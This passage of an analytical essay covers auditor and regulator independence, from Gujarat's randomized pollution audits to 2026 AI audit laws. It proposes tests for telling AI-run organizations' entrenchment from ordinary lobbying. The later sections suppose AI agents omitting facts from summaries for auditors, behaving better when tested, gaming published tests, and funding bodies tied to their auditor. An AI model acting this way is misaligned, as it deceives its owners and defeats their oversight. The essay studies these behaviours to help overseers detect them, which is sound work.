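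Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out if they didn't. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28%. The dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties, made most of the reductions.

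Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one. The false reports therefore came mainly from the terms on which plants hired auditors, and replacing dishonest firms with honest ones would not have been enough.

The plants received all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Without the repeat checks, a plant could secretly pay the auditor it was randomly assigned. If plants could still choose, auditors known for leniency would still win clients, and if the fee were too low, even an honest auditor could not afford the laboratory work. The researchers did find some evidence that the second-year bonuses helped on their own, though it did not come from random assignment.

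Repeating a fifth of the checks makes habitual cheating very risky. An audit team with the maximum of 15 plants makes 45 visits a year. If each visit has an independent 20% chance of a repeat check, the chance that none is rechecked is 0.8⁴⁵, or about one in 23,000. An auditor who lies on only one visit has an 80% chance of avoiding a repeat check on it.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report to their funder, estimates that the new system cost about $580 more per plant each year, $400 for proper audits and $180 for repeat checks. It values the cleaner air and water at $7,275 per plant, based on what China and Colombia charge for pollution. Both estimates are rough, and the researchers could not rule out that society gained nothing overall.

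A separate part of the project raised government inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 per plant each year. Officials cited the plants that got extra inspections for violations more than twice as often, but in a preliminary analysis, pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers thought this was because a citation is several steps away from a serious penalty.

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software makes the draw, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant.

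### Rules for financial auditors

Financial audits are harder to check than pollution readings. An engineer can repeat a measurement a few days later, but two honest accountants may disagree about how much a company should set aside for customers' unpaid bills. Researchers therefore judge audit rules by indirect signs, such as whether a company later has to correct its accounts.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 stopped American audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. The evidence that this improved audits is weak. In 2004, William Kinney and two colleagues studied fees from before the ban. For two of the banned services, designing financial computer systems and internal auditing, they found no clear link between the fees and later corrections to the companies' accounts. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditor, which the Act still allows,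 made fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors learned something useful about the company from the tax work. A ban could still prevent a rare disaster that such averages would not show, but it can also leave auditors knowing less about their clients.

The Act also took the choice of auditor away from managers and gave it to an audit committee of independent directors. This is closer to the Gujarat reform, though the committee is still part of the company. April Klein found in 2002 that American companies adjusted their earnings less when most of the committee was independent, but she found no further reduction when every member was. Khanna and colleagues' study of fraud suggested that an independent audit committee may be one of the few standard safeguards that work against a well-connected chief executive. Both results are correlations, and honest companies may choose more independent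 committees.

Another rule makes companies change audit firms after a set time. Italy introduced such a rule in 1975, at first allowing an auditor up to three terms of three years. Reforms in 2005 and 2006 replaced these with a single nine-year term for auditors of listed companies, who cannot be reappointed straight away. In one study, Mara Cameran and colleagues found that new auditors spent more hours on the work but that the accounts were less reliable in the first three years after a change than later. In another, on the original rule, they found that auditors were stricter in their final three-year term, when they could no longer hope for renewal.

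The Italian studies suggest that rotation makes auditors more independent but less knowledgeable about the company, and that auditors are lenient because they hope to be reappointed. If so, a single long term, like the one Italy now uses, might work better than several short ones. Rotation alone can achieve little, as Gujarat's old system shows. It had a three-year limit, but each new auditor still had to please the plant to get the job. Since 2016, the European Union has generally required listed companies to change auditors after ten years, though countries may allow 20 if the company invites competing bids. In the United States, three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation before the 2002 Act, but Congress did not adopt it.

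The evidence for inspecting auditors is better. The 2002 Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American-listed companies and can fine them. Some foreign governments did not let it inspect audit firms in their countries. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Those whom the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that refused inspections may differ in other ways, but the result fits the repeat checks in Gujarat, where auditors also knew that someone might review their work.

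### Waiting before joining industry

Many governments make officials wait before taking certain jobs in industry or lobbying their old colleagues. A short wait may do little to reduce the temptation to favor a future employer. Suppose a company would pay an inspector $100,000 a year more than the government does, and she expects to work for another 20 years. A one-year ban lowers her gain from $2 million to $1.9 million, so she still has almost as much reason to please the company. The ban does more to limit how she can use her government contacts for a new employer while those contacts are recent.

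Joseph Kalmenovitz and two colleagues studied American federal restrictions on what officials can do after leaving government, which apply only to those paid above a threshold. They found an unusual number of salaries just below it. In agencies with broad regulatory power, they estimated that about a third of the affected regulators gave up around 5% of their potential pay to avoid the restrictions. These officials also issued fewer and less costly rules.

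The study is good evidence that officials care about future jobs in industry, and that some will avoid a restriction if they can. It is weaker evidence about whether a longer or stricter ban would make them tougher. A strict ban also makes recruiting harder, because an engineer who would be barred from her profession for two years after leaving the regulator has a good reason never to join it. This matters most in new fields such as AI, where industry employs many of the people who understand the technology.

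### Pressure through politicians

An organization that can't influence a regulator directly may approach the politicians who control the regulator's job. American law used to limit this. In the 1935 case *Humphrey's Executor*, the Supreme Court let Congress create agencies whose leaders the president could dismiss only for cause, such as neglect of duty.

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The ruling lets presidents dismiss the heads of most independent regulators at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The Court treated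 the Federal Reserve separately in a second case that day, *Trump v. Cook*.

President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025, leaving only Republicans. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court's decision also put in doubt the protections of several other agencies, including the one that deals with unsafe products.

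A reasonable argument for letting a president dismiss regulators is that voters can then hold him responsible for their decisions, and he can remove one who has become too close to an industry. But he can also remove one who is too hard on a company he likes, so a company with access to him has more to gain from using that access. The ruling is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on enforcement.

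The PCAOB had little protection even before the ruling. The SEC appoints its members, approves its budget and, since a Supreme Court decision in 2010, can dismiss them at will. In July 2025, the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, stepped down at the request of the SEC's chairman. That year the House voted to abolish the board and move its work to the SEC, but the Senate left this out of the final law.

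Listed companies fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee and can't choose who inspects their auditor, so the board is well protected from them. It is much less protected from a president who sympathizes with the companies, because the president can replace the SEC's commissioners, who can replace the board's members.

### Who controls an AI auditor?

Several American laws and promises made in 2026 call for outsiders to check companies that develop AI. People run these companies, but the same rules may become a model for checking AI-run organizations. The table compares the new arrangements with the reformed system in Gujarat.

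| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker can see | Who can dismiss the checker | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's reformed audits | A random draw | A central fund | The plant and its pollution | The regulator | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary | Presumably the developer, by hiring another next year | Yes, from 2028 |
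| California SB 813 | The developer, from a state-approved group | The developer | What the developer agrees to show | The developer; the state can also withdraw approval | Not on developers |
| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | What the company agrees to show | Presumably the company | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Presumably the company | Not settled | Probably more than a visiting auditor | Presumably the company | No |

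Illinois has the strongest of the new rules. From 2028, developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow the law and that their internal controls work, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment can't depend on the audit's result.

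The auditor must also receive unredacted copies of documents the developer published in redacted form, though Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer may set security and confidentiality conditions. The public gets only a "high-level summary," which the developer must publish within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

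Illinois's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These are small sums for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. But Illinois voters elect the attorney general, so the president cannot dismiss him.

The auditor still depends on the developer to hire her again, as auditors in Gujarat depended on the plants they audited under the old system. So the experiment gives some reason to expect lenient AI audits in Illinois, though a large audit firm may have more reputation to protect than a small pollution auditor.

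California's SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency can withdraw approval from an organization with a serious conflict of interest. An approved organization may charge the developer market rates, but its pay can't depend on what it finds, and it must report changes in its funding to the state each year.

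No developer has to hire one of these organizations, and the law gives the organizations no right to see a developer's records. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the framework as voluntary. A developer may still want an audit because a court can consider it if someone sues over harm from an AI system, but this also gives the developer more reason to buy a favourable report.

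On the same day, the governor signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A March 2026 draft also banned conflicts of interest and provided for misconduct reports, according to AGORA's machine-written summary, *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that an earlier draft covered only audits required by another state law. If the final version kept this limit, the register might have little effect on oversight of the most advanced models, because California does not require independent audits of their developers.

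California and Illinois each have part of what Gujarat introduced. Illinois requires developers to be audited, and California will have a list of approved checkers. A state with both could choose an auditor from the list at random and pay her from a fund that every developer contributes to. It would need enough qualified auditors for a meaningful random choice, and some would have to recuse themselves because they already worked for a developer.

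Repeat checks would also have to work differently. In Gujarat they caught habitual cheating because each auditor made many visits. If each developer has one audit a year and the state repeats a fifth of all audits, a false report will go unchecked four times out of five. With so few developers, the state could repeat part of every audit.

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of late September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text, which promises internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors who receive the results.

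Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will meet to set standards themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms partly as telling the companies to police themselves. The board committee could still help if it, rather than management, chose and dismissed the auditor, as at a listed company. According to the accord, its steps may later become law.

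Earlier that month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. An evaluator who works there every day should notice things that a visitor would miss, but may also start to see the company's problems as its staff do. Boeing's delegates had excellent access and still came under pressure, because Boeing paid and promoted them. The evaluators' independence will probably depend more on who employs them and whether they can report a problem without the company's permission than on where they work.

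### When the pressure comes from an AI system

Most of these rules assume that influence takes the form of money or jobs. They still help when an AI-run organization has a human auditor, because a bribe tempts her just as much if an AI agent offers it. They do much less against influence that involves neither. For example, an agent could offer to summarize ten thousand pages for the auditor and leave out one awkward contract, and she would have no financial interest to declare.

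Rules about people changing jobs also miss some ways an AI system can connect an auditor to a client. Suppose an audit firm uses an AI agent to examine the residents' association, and the association hires the same agent a week later. If the agent keeps its memory, it brings a record of which invoices the auditor never opened. No employee has changed jobs, so a waiting period would not apply. The firm could prevent this leak by keeping the agent's memory under its own control and deleting it after the audit.

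Changing audit firms may not bring a fresh view if the old and new firms rely on the same model. California's SB 813 might help, because it calls for a verifier to have "no operational or management dependence" on the party it assesses. A verifier that uses a developer's model to assess that developer arguably has such a dependence. The state agency has not yet decided how to apply the phrase, and it could require verifiers to disclose which models they use.

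Penalties also deter an AI agent less, because it has no career to lose. If the owners don't know what the agent is doing, a fine on the organization punishes people the agent has also deceived.

Random assignment of overseers and repeat checks make pressure less useful, whether it comes from a greedy manager or from an AI agent trying to finish its task. But the organization must not be able to control the assignments or predict the checks. Duflo and colleagues noted that plants in both groups knew when their auditor would visit and could have turned on their pollution filters for the day. The experiments on blackmail suggest that an AI system that recognizes a test could likewise behave better while it is being tested.

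Checks on an AI-run organization should look like its ordinary work and use evidence its agents did not supply. The residents could choose their accountant by lot and pay her from an account the agents cannot use. She could then pick one in five repair invoices at random and call the plumber, using a number she found herself.

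## How can entrenchment be told from ordinary political activity?

Repeat checks can expose a false invoice, but they can't show why an organization hired a lobbyist. If an insurer's owners want profit, AI agents that serve them faithfully will often lobby for rules that are cheaper to comply with, as many human-run companies do. Agents trying to protect themselves from correction might hire the same lobbyist with the same instructions.

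Human executives may have ordered what looks like drift by AI systems. For example, a finance chief might tell the agents to keep some weak figures from the auditor. The organization would then be acting against its owners' wishes, even though the agents had followed their instructions. The owners need to know whether the agents disobeyed or an executive gave the order, because they would change or replace a disobedient system but dismiss a dishonest executive. If the owners themselves wanted the organization to lobby, only the public has grounds to object.

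### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set three requirements for anyone who claims that an industry has captured a regulator. The claimant has to:

- define the public interest clearly enough that someone could show the definition to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

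A benefit to the industry is not enough to show entrenchment, because almost any rule benefits somebody. A motive is not enough either. Carpenter and Moss compare it to a son's bitter argument with his father days before someone murdered the father. The police should investigate the son, but the argument alone would not convict him.

Scholars have often inferred capture from weaker evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the federal railroad commission, because the commission would come to see things as the railroads did. Later writers quoted his letter as evidence of capture, but it records a prediction by a man with a stake in the matter and is weak evidence of what the commission later did. Stigler encouraged a similar shortcut when he told economists to deduce a law's purpose from its effects.

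Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases, but they think false diagnoses are far more common. The American board that kept new airlines out of the market probably comes closest to meeting all three requirements, but even in that case there is no firm proof that the airlines' actions produced the policy.

Even when capture is proven, the right remedy depends on how severe it is. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would gain from scrapping or completely replacing it. They suspect that much capture is weak. Owners can use the same distinction. If their agents have slanted one report to the auditor, a new rule may be enough, but if no report can be trusted, the owners need new agents.

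In other ways, an owner worried about entrenchment needs a different standard. She needs to detect drift rather than harm to the public interest, and she can't wait for the attempt to succeed. If agents try to make the auditor more lenient and fail, they have captured nobody, but she should still find out why they tried. She would also face two practical obstacles to detecting capture that an essay in ProMarket mentions, the lack of a metric and the lack of qualified people who could apply one without bias.

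### Who gains from corporate political spending

If political spending mostly served managers and not owners, the spending itself would be a sign of drift. *Corporate Political Donations* (Aggarwal, Meschke and Wang, 2012) tested this on American listed companies between 1991 and 2004, about 11% of which donated company funds to national parties or tax-exempt political groups. Donors' shares did worse after larger donations, the opposite of what a good investment should produce. Each extra $10,000 was associated with a return 0.074 percentage points lower over the following year, after allowing for common sources of risk. For the median donor, worth $1.8 billion, that is a loss of $1.33 million.

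A $10,000 donation is unlikely to cost shareholders 133 times its value, and Aggarwal and colleagues treat it as a symptom of managers who are generally careless with shareholders' money. Donors tended to be large companies that had spare cash and invested little in research. When they announced an acquisition, their shares did about 0.7 percentage points worse than other buyers' shares, after adjustment for the type of company and deal. Companies also gave more if the chief executive chaired the board, and less if institutions such as pension funds owned more of the shares.

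Some of the money seems to have reflected managers' personal preferences. Among the 20 biggest corporate donors, the correlation between the chief executive's party leaning and the company's was 0.75. Of 40 large donors whom President George W. Bush's administration picked as ambassadors, 33 were company chief executives, presidents or founders, or members of their immediate families. An ambassadorship benefits the executive but does little for shareholders. But executives may also give personally to help the company. *Motivations for Corporate Political Activity* found that they tend to support the same candidates as their company's political action committee, and that selfish and strategic motives may operate together.

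Other results fit the theory less well. The link between donations and poor returns became stronger after Aggarwal and colleagues adjusted for the quality of governance. Either their measures of governance miss much of the problem, or something besides careless management is involved. They also describe a rival study in which companies whose committees supported more candidates later earned higher returns, though those committees spend employees' money rather than the company's.

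Telling entrenchment from ordinary political activity depends heavily on the industry. Coates (2012), in *Corporate Politics, Governance, and Value Before and After Citizens United*, studied the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In industries that depend on regulation or government business, nearly every company was politically active, and this activity was not linked to the company's value or its shareholders' power. In most other industries, politically active companies had lower values and less powerful shareholders. Of the chief executives in office in 2000 who had retired by 2011, 11% went on to political positions.

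Coates also used the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*, which let companies spend freely on elections. Companies that had been politically active in 2008 were worth less in 2010 than others. *Update on Corporate Political Activity* (Coates, 2012) estimated the loss to shareholders at $104 billion, with a 95% confidence interval of $13 billion to $195 billion. Coates responded to concerns about reverse causation by pointing out that a company's value in 2010 cannot have caused its lobbying in 2008, but managers who see trouble coming may lobby before it arrives. He does not claim to have proved that political activity lowers a company's value.

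Coates was replying to Shapiro and Dowson (2012), who defended the older view that political spending benefits shareholders. He objected that both worked for a consultancy with politically active clients, which is a reason to read their report carefully but does not refute it. Other evidence supports them. *Citizens United vs. FEC and Corporate Political Activism* (2019) found that shares in politically connected companies did worse than others when the Court ruled, by an estimated $6.9 million per connection. If connections lost value because the ruling opened another route to influence, investors must have valued them before.

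Some political spending also follows owners' wishes directly. *Investing in influence* argues that large investors make the political giving of companies they own more like their own giving. This spending hasn't drifted from what those investors want, though smaller shareholders may never have agreed to it.

Political spending is therefore weak evidence of drift in most industries, and almost no evidence of it in a heavily regulated industry such as insurance.

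### Counting the defences around management

Another approach is to ignore political spending and measure how hard it is to remove the people in charge. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, define entrenchment as protection from removal or from its consequences. They started from 24 provisions that favour management and picked six that shareholders had often opposed:

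- a staggered board, whose members come up for election in different years, so that shareholders cannot replace them all at once;
- limits on shareholders' power to change the company's bylaws;
- a requirement for more than a simple majority to approve a merger;
- a similar requirement for changing the company's charter;
- a poison pill, which makes a hostile takeover very expensive;
- a golden parachute, which pays executives generously if they lose their jobs after a takeover.

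A company's score is the number of these six provisions it has. Companies with higher scores had lower values, while the other 18 provisions showed no such link. Between 1990 and 2003, an investor who bought shares in companies scoring zero and bet against those scoring five or six would have earned about 7% a year more than the investment's risk would explain.

Managers of weak companies have the most reason to protect themselves, so low value may cause high scores. To test this, Bebchuk and colleagues compared companies' scores in 1990 with their values near the end of the period. High scores still went with low values after they adjusted for value in 1990, which suggests that initial weakness does not explain the whole link, but they left the question of causation open.

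The data turned out to be poor. Karthaus, von Meyerinck and Schmid (2021), in *Consequences of Data Errors for the Validity of the E-index*, checked E-index scores against other databases and found that errors had substantially exaggerated the link with firm value. *Cleaning Corporate Governance* reports an error rate above 80% in the older index built from all 24 provisions. Larcker, Reiss and Xiao (2015), in *Corporate Governance Data and Measures Revisited*, found that such data for the 1990s no longer predicted unusual returns once corrected.

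Cremers, Masconale and Sepe make a more basic criticism in *What Matters in Governance?* (2017), using data from 1978 to 2008. Directors can adopt three of the six provisions alone (poison pills, golden parachutes and limits on changing bylaws), and these were associated with lower company value. The other three need shareholders' approval and were associated with higher value. Cremers and colleagues suggest that shareholders sometimes gain by promising to leave a board in place while a long project matures. Shareholders may also grant such protection more readily to companies they already trust. Under either explanation, the same defence can mean different things depending on who agreed to it.

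An owner could draw up a similar list for an AI-run organization, which might include supplier accounts that no person can open, contracts that lapse if the organization changes its AI system, and rules that only the agents can edit. A long list would show that the agents had become hard to replace. To find out whether this was drift, the owner would have to check who had approved each item.

### Six tests

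The tests in this table are a proposal that combines evidence from human-run firms with the definition of drift. Nobody has measured how well they work on AI-run organizations.

| Question | Answer that suggests entrenchment | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What is the aim? | Weaker supervision of the organization itself | The supervision duplicates another check |
| Did informed owners approve? | No, or they saw a misleading summary | They had delegated small decisions of this kind |
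| Did the organization disclose it? | It hid the payment or its purpose | The recipient keeps all its members' dues private |
| Who benefits? | Managers or agents, at the owners' expense | A reasonable bet for the owners failed |
| Did it follow an adverse finding? | It began soon afterwards | The finding was wrong, or the plan was older |
| Did an individual overseer gain? | She received a job, fee or gift | She won an open competition for the work |

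The question about approval deserves the most weight because it bears most directly on drift. But an owner who signs off on a budget line called "industry relations" has approved very little unless she knows who will receive the money, what the organization hopes to get, and whether the recipient has any role in overseeing the organization. Even informed approval shows only that the agents have not drifted. Owners who knowingly approve a bribe are still guilty of bribery.

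The aim matters because most political activity concerns taxes, subsidies or the rules for a whole industry. Correia's results on companies that lobbied the SEC suggested that money aimed at an organization's own enforcer is more worrying. Still, an organization may have good reasons to want its supervision changed. For example, a regulator might demand the same 300-page report that another agency already receives.

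Hidden spending is a bad sign mainly when the organization hides it from its owners. Aggarwal and colleagues mention, without giving figures, that donations were less strongly linked to poor returns at companies that disclosed them more fully. Disclosure may discourage wasteful gifts, or careful managers may both disclose more and waste less.

Who benefits has to be judged by what the organization knew when it decided to act. In 2011 AT&T spent more than $5 million on lobbyists and public relations while trying to buy a rival, T-Mobile. The purchase failed and cost AT&T a $3 billion fee. Coates uses this as an example of politics harming shareholders. It did cost them money, but the managers could have expected the deal to be profitable for shareholders. For an AI agent, a benefit would be something like wider permissions, fewer checks, or a better score on whatever its instructions reward.

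The timing of political activity is easy to observe but can be misleading. The companies Lamont studied attacked short sellers after being accused, and the fraudulent companies Yu and Yu studied lobbied more during their frauds, but honest organizations also defend themselves. The date an organization decided to make a payment is more useful than the date it paid, since large payments often take months to arrange.

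Individual overseers rarely gain from ordinary political activity, so such a gain is stronger evidence of entrenchment than a large lobbying budget. A budget far above that of similar companies is a reason to investigate, but it is not enough to establish entrenchment.

### Two insurers with the same budget

Tidewater and Larkfield are two invented home insurers. At both, AI agents set prices, handle claims and keep the accounts under a board of human directors. Each company has $2 million a year for lobbying and related grants.

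Tidewater spends its money lobbying the state to let insurers use newer flood maps, which would allow higher prices for houses on low ground. The directors discussed the plan in January, with an estimate of what it would earn. Tidewater reports the lobbying under its own name, no recent finding has gone against it, and it gives nothing to anyone at the regulator.

Tidewater passes all six tests, so its owners have no reason to think that their agents have stopped serving them. Its lobbying may still be bad for the public, since families on low ground could lose affordable cover. If the state agreed to what Tidewater wants, a critic trying to prove capture would have to define the public interest in flood insurance and show that Tidewater had moved the rule away from it. She might well fail, because prices that reflect real risk also discourage people from building where it floods.

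In January, Larkfield's directors approve $2 million for "industry relations" without seeing a list of recipients. In April, Larkfield's auditor reports that the agents have set aside $15 million too little for flood claims. In May, the agents give $600,000 to the auditor's professional body for a conference and a new committee on flood reserves. The professional body names Larkfield as a sponsor on its website.

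The grant concerns Larkfield's own supervision, came a month after an adverse finding, and lacked informed approval. If the reserves are too low, a friendlier auditor would also leave the owners with an unexpected loss. But Larkfield did not hide the grant from the public, and there is no evidence yet that the auditor gained personally.

Perhaps the profession's guidance on flood reserves is out of date and the agents wanted experts to improve it. They may have agreed to the grant in February, before they knew what the auditor would find. Or the finance chief may have told them to make it because her bonus depended on this year's profit. In that case, the organization would still be drifting from its owners' interests, but replacing the agents would not remove the cause.

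The directors can act before settling this. They can delay the grant, ask the professional body who first proposed it and when, and pay an independent actuary to recalculate the reserves. If the actuary also finds a $15 million gap, the agents will have to explain the gap as well as the sponsorship.

### How often a warning would be right

Even a good test gives many false alarms if entrenchment is rare. In an invented example, a regulator watches 1,000 AI-run organizations, 50 of which are entrenching themselves. The regulator flags any organization that lobbies about its own supervision, as 60% of the entrenching organizations and 20% of the rest do.

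The regulator raises 220 flags, 30 at entrenching organizations and 190 at others, so about 14% are correct. She then adds a payment flag for organizations that fund a body connected with their auditor soon after a critical report. The payment flag catches 40% of entrenching organizations and 4% of the rest. If the two flags are independent within each group, 12 of the 30 entrenching organizations will have both, along with about 8 of the 190 others, so about 60% of the organizations with both flags will be entrenching.

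The same calculation is quicker with odds. The starting odds of entrenchment are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The lobbying flag is three times as common among entrenching organizations as among others, and the payment flag is ten times as common:

(1 ÷ 19) × 3 × 10 = 30 ÷ 19, or about 61%

Multiplying is valid only if the flags are independent within each group. That is, among healthy organizations, those that lobby about their supervision must be no more likely than the others to fund the auditor's professional body, and the same must hold among entrenching ones. This may well be false, because a proposed change in accounting rules could lead many healthy insurers to do both.

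| Which organizations have the flags | Entrenching | Others | Share that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lobbying flag | 30 | 190 | 14% |
| Both flags, if independent | 12 | about 8 | 61% |
| Both flags, if they often coincide at healthy organizations | 12 | 20 | 38% |
| Both flags, if the payment flag never appears alone | 20 | 38 | 34% |

In each of the last three cases, the payment flag appears at 20 entrenching organizations and 38 others, and only its overlap with the lobbying flag changes. If the payment flag never appears without the lobbying flag, having both flags is no more informative than having the payment flag.

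The six tests are likely to overlap in the same way. Larkfield's dispute with its auditor explains both the timing and the subject of the grant, so counting these as two warnings would exaggerate the case against Larkfield. Evidence from different sources is more likely to be independent. A bank record and a conversation with the auditor are stronger evidence together than two entries in a summary that the agents wrote.

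The result also depends on how common entrenchment is among AI-run organizations, which nobody knows. With independent flags, 23% of double flags would be correct if 10 of the 1,000 organizations were entrenching, and 77% if 100 were.

How sure the regulator has to be depends on what she plans to do. A 14% chance is enough to justify a phone call, even though most of the 220 organizations will have a good answer, but shutting down an insurer on that basis would be reckless. A 61% chance would narrowly meet the "more likely than not" standard that American civil courts use for most claims. But that figure describes a group of 20 organizations, about 8 of which have done nothing wrong, so she should want evidence about a specific organization before punishing it. If she always waits for both flags, she will miss 38 of the 50 entrenching organizations, because they never show both.

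### What complete logs would add

Carpenter and Moss observe that people who claim capture has occurred very often say nothing about the industry's intent, because attempts to influence regulators are hard to document. Intent could be easier to establish in an AI-run organization, because its software can record every message the agents send, every document they open and every payment they propose. Larkfield's log might show that the agents first mentioned the professional body two days after the auditor's report, and that one of them expected the grant to make her more cooperative. It might equally show a plan from February that doesn't mention her.

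A log that covers only the agents can mislead. Suppose the finance chief asks for the grant in an unrecorded phone call, and an assistant then enters a short instruction without her name. The agents would appear to have acted alone. To tell an executive's scheme from an AI system's drift, owners would need a rule that agents act only on recorded instructions from a named person.

The reasons that agents write down may not be what drives their behaviour, and the blackmail experiments left this uncertain too. A log is more reliable evidence of what agents did. It can show that an agent opened the auditor's report on Monday and drafted the grant on Wednesday, whatever reason the agent gave, but only if the log is stored where the agents can't edit it.

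There would also be far too many messages to read. If Larkfield's agents write 50,000 a day, a person who spends ten seconds on each can read about 6% of them in eight hours. Searching for suspicious remarks would produce false alarms. If one harmless message in 100,000 looks incriminating out of context, Larkfield will produce about 180 of them a year. Directors would do better to start with a short list of important events, such as payments to outside bodies, and read the messages that led up to each one. An AI system could help with the search, preferably one built on a different model from Larkfield's agents.

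### When organizations know the tests

Any published test gives organizations a reason to pass it without improving. Bebchuk and colleagues worried about this with the governance ratings that advisory firms sell to investors. One rating used 61 features of a company and another used more than 600. A company could raise its score through unimportant changes, then cite the score as a reason to avoid the few important ones.

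AI agents could adapt to a test without planning to deceive anyone. If their instructions penalize them whenever a regulator raises a flag, they may learn which payments cause flags and stop making them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 organizations are entrenching, and the regulator flags any organization that lobbies about its own supervision. If entrenching organizations learn to do this no more often than healthy ones, so that 20% of each group do it, the regulator raises 200 flags, of which 10 are correct. That is 5%, the same rate she would expect from picking organizations at random.

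Keeping the tests secret would slow this down, but it would be unfair to organizations that want to comply and would make an arbitrary regulator harder to challenge. It may be better for the regulator to publish the questions but choose unpredictably which payments to examine and when.

Some tests are also harder to cheat than others. Agents can stay below a spending limit by splitting a $600,000 grant to the auditor's professional body into ten smaller grants. But to get the owners' informed approval, they have to tell the owners who the money is for, which gives the owners a chance to refuse. The agents could lie about the recipient, but the owners can ask the professional body what it received.
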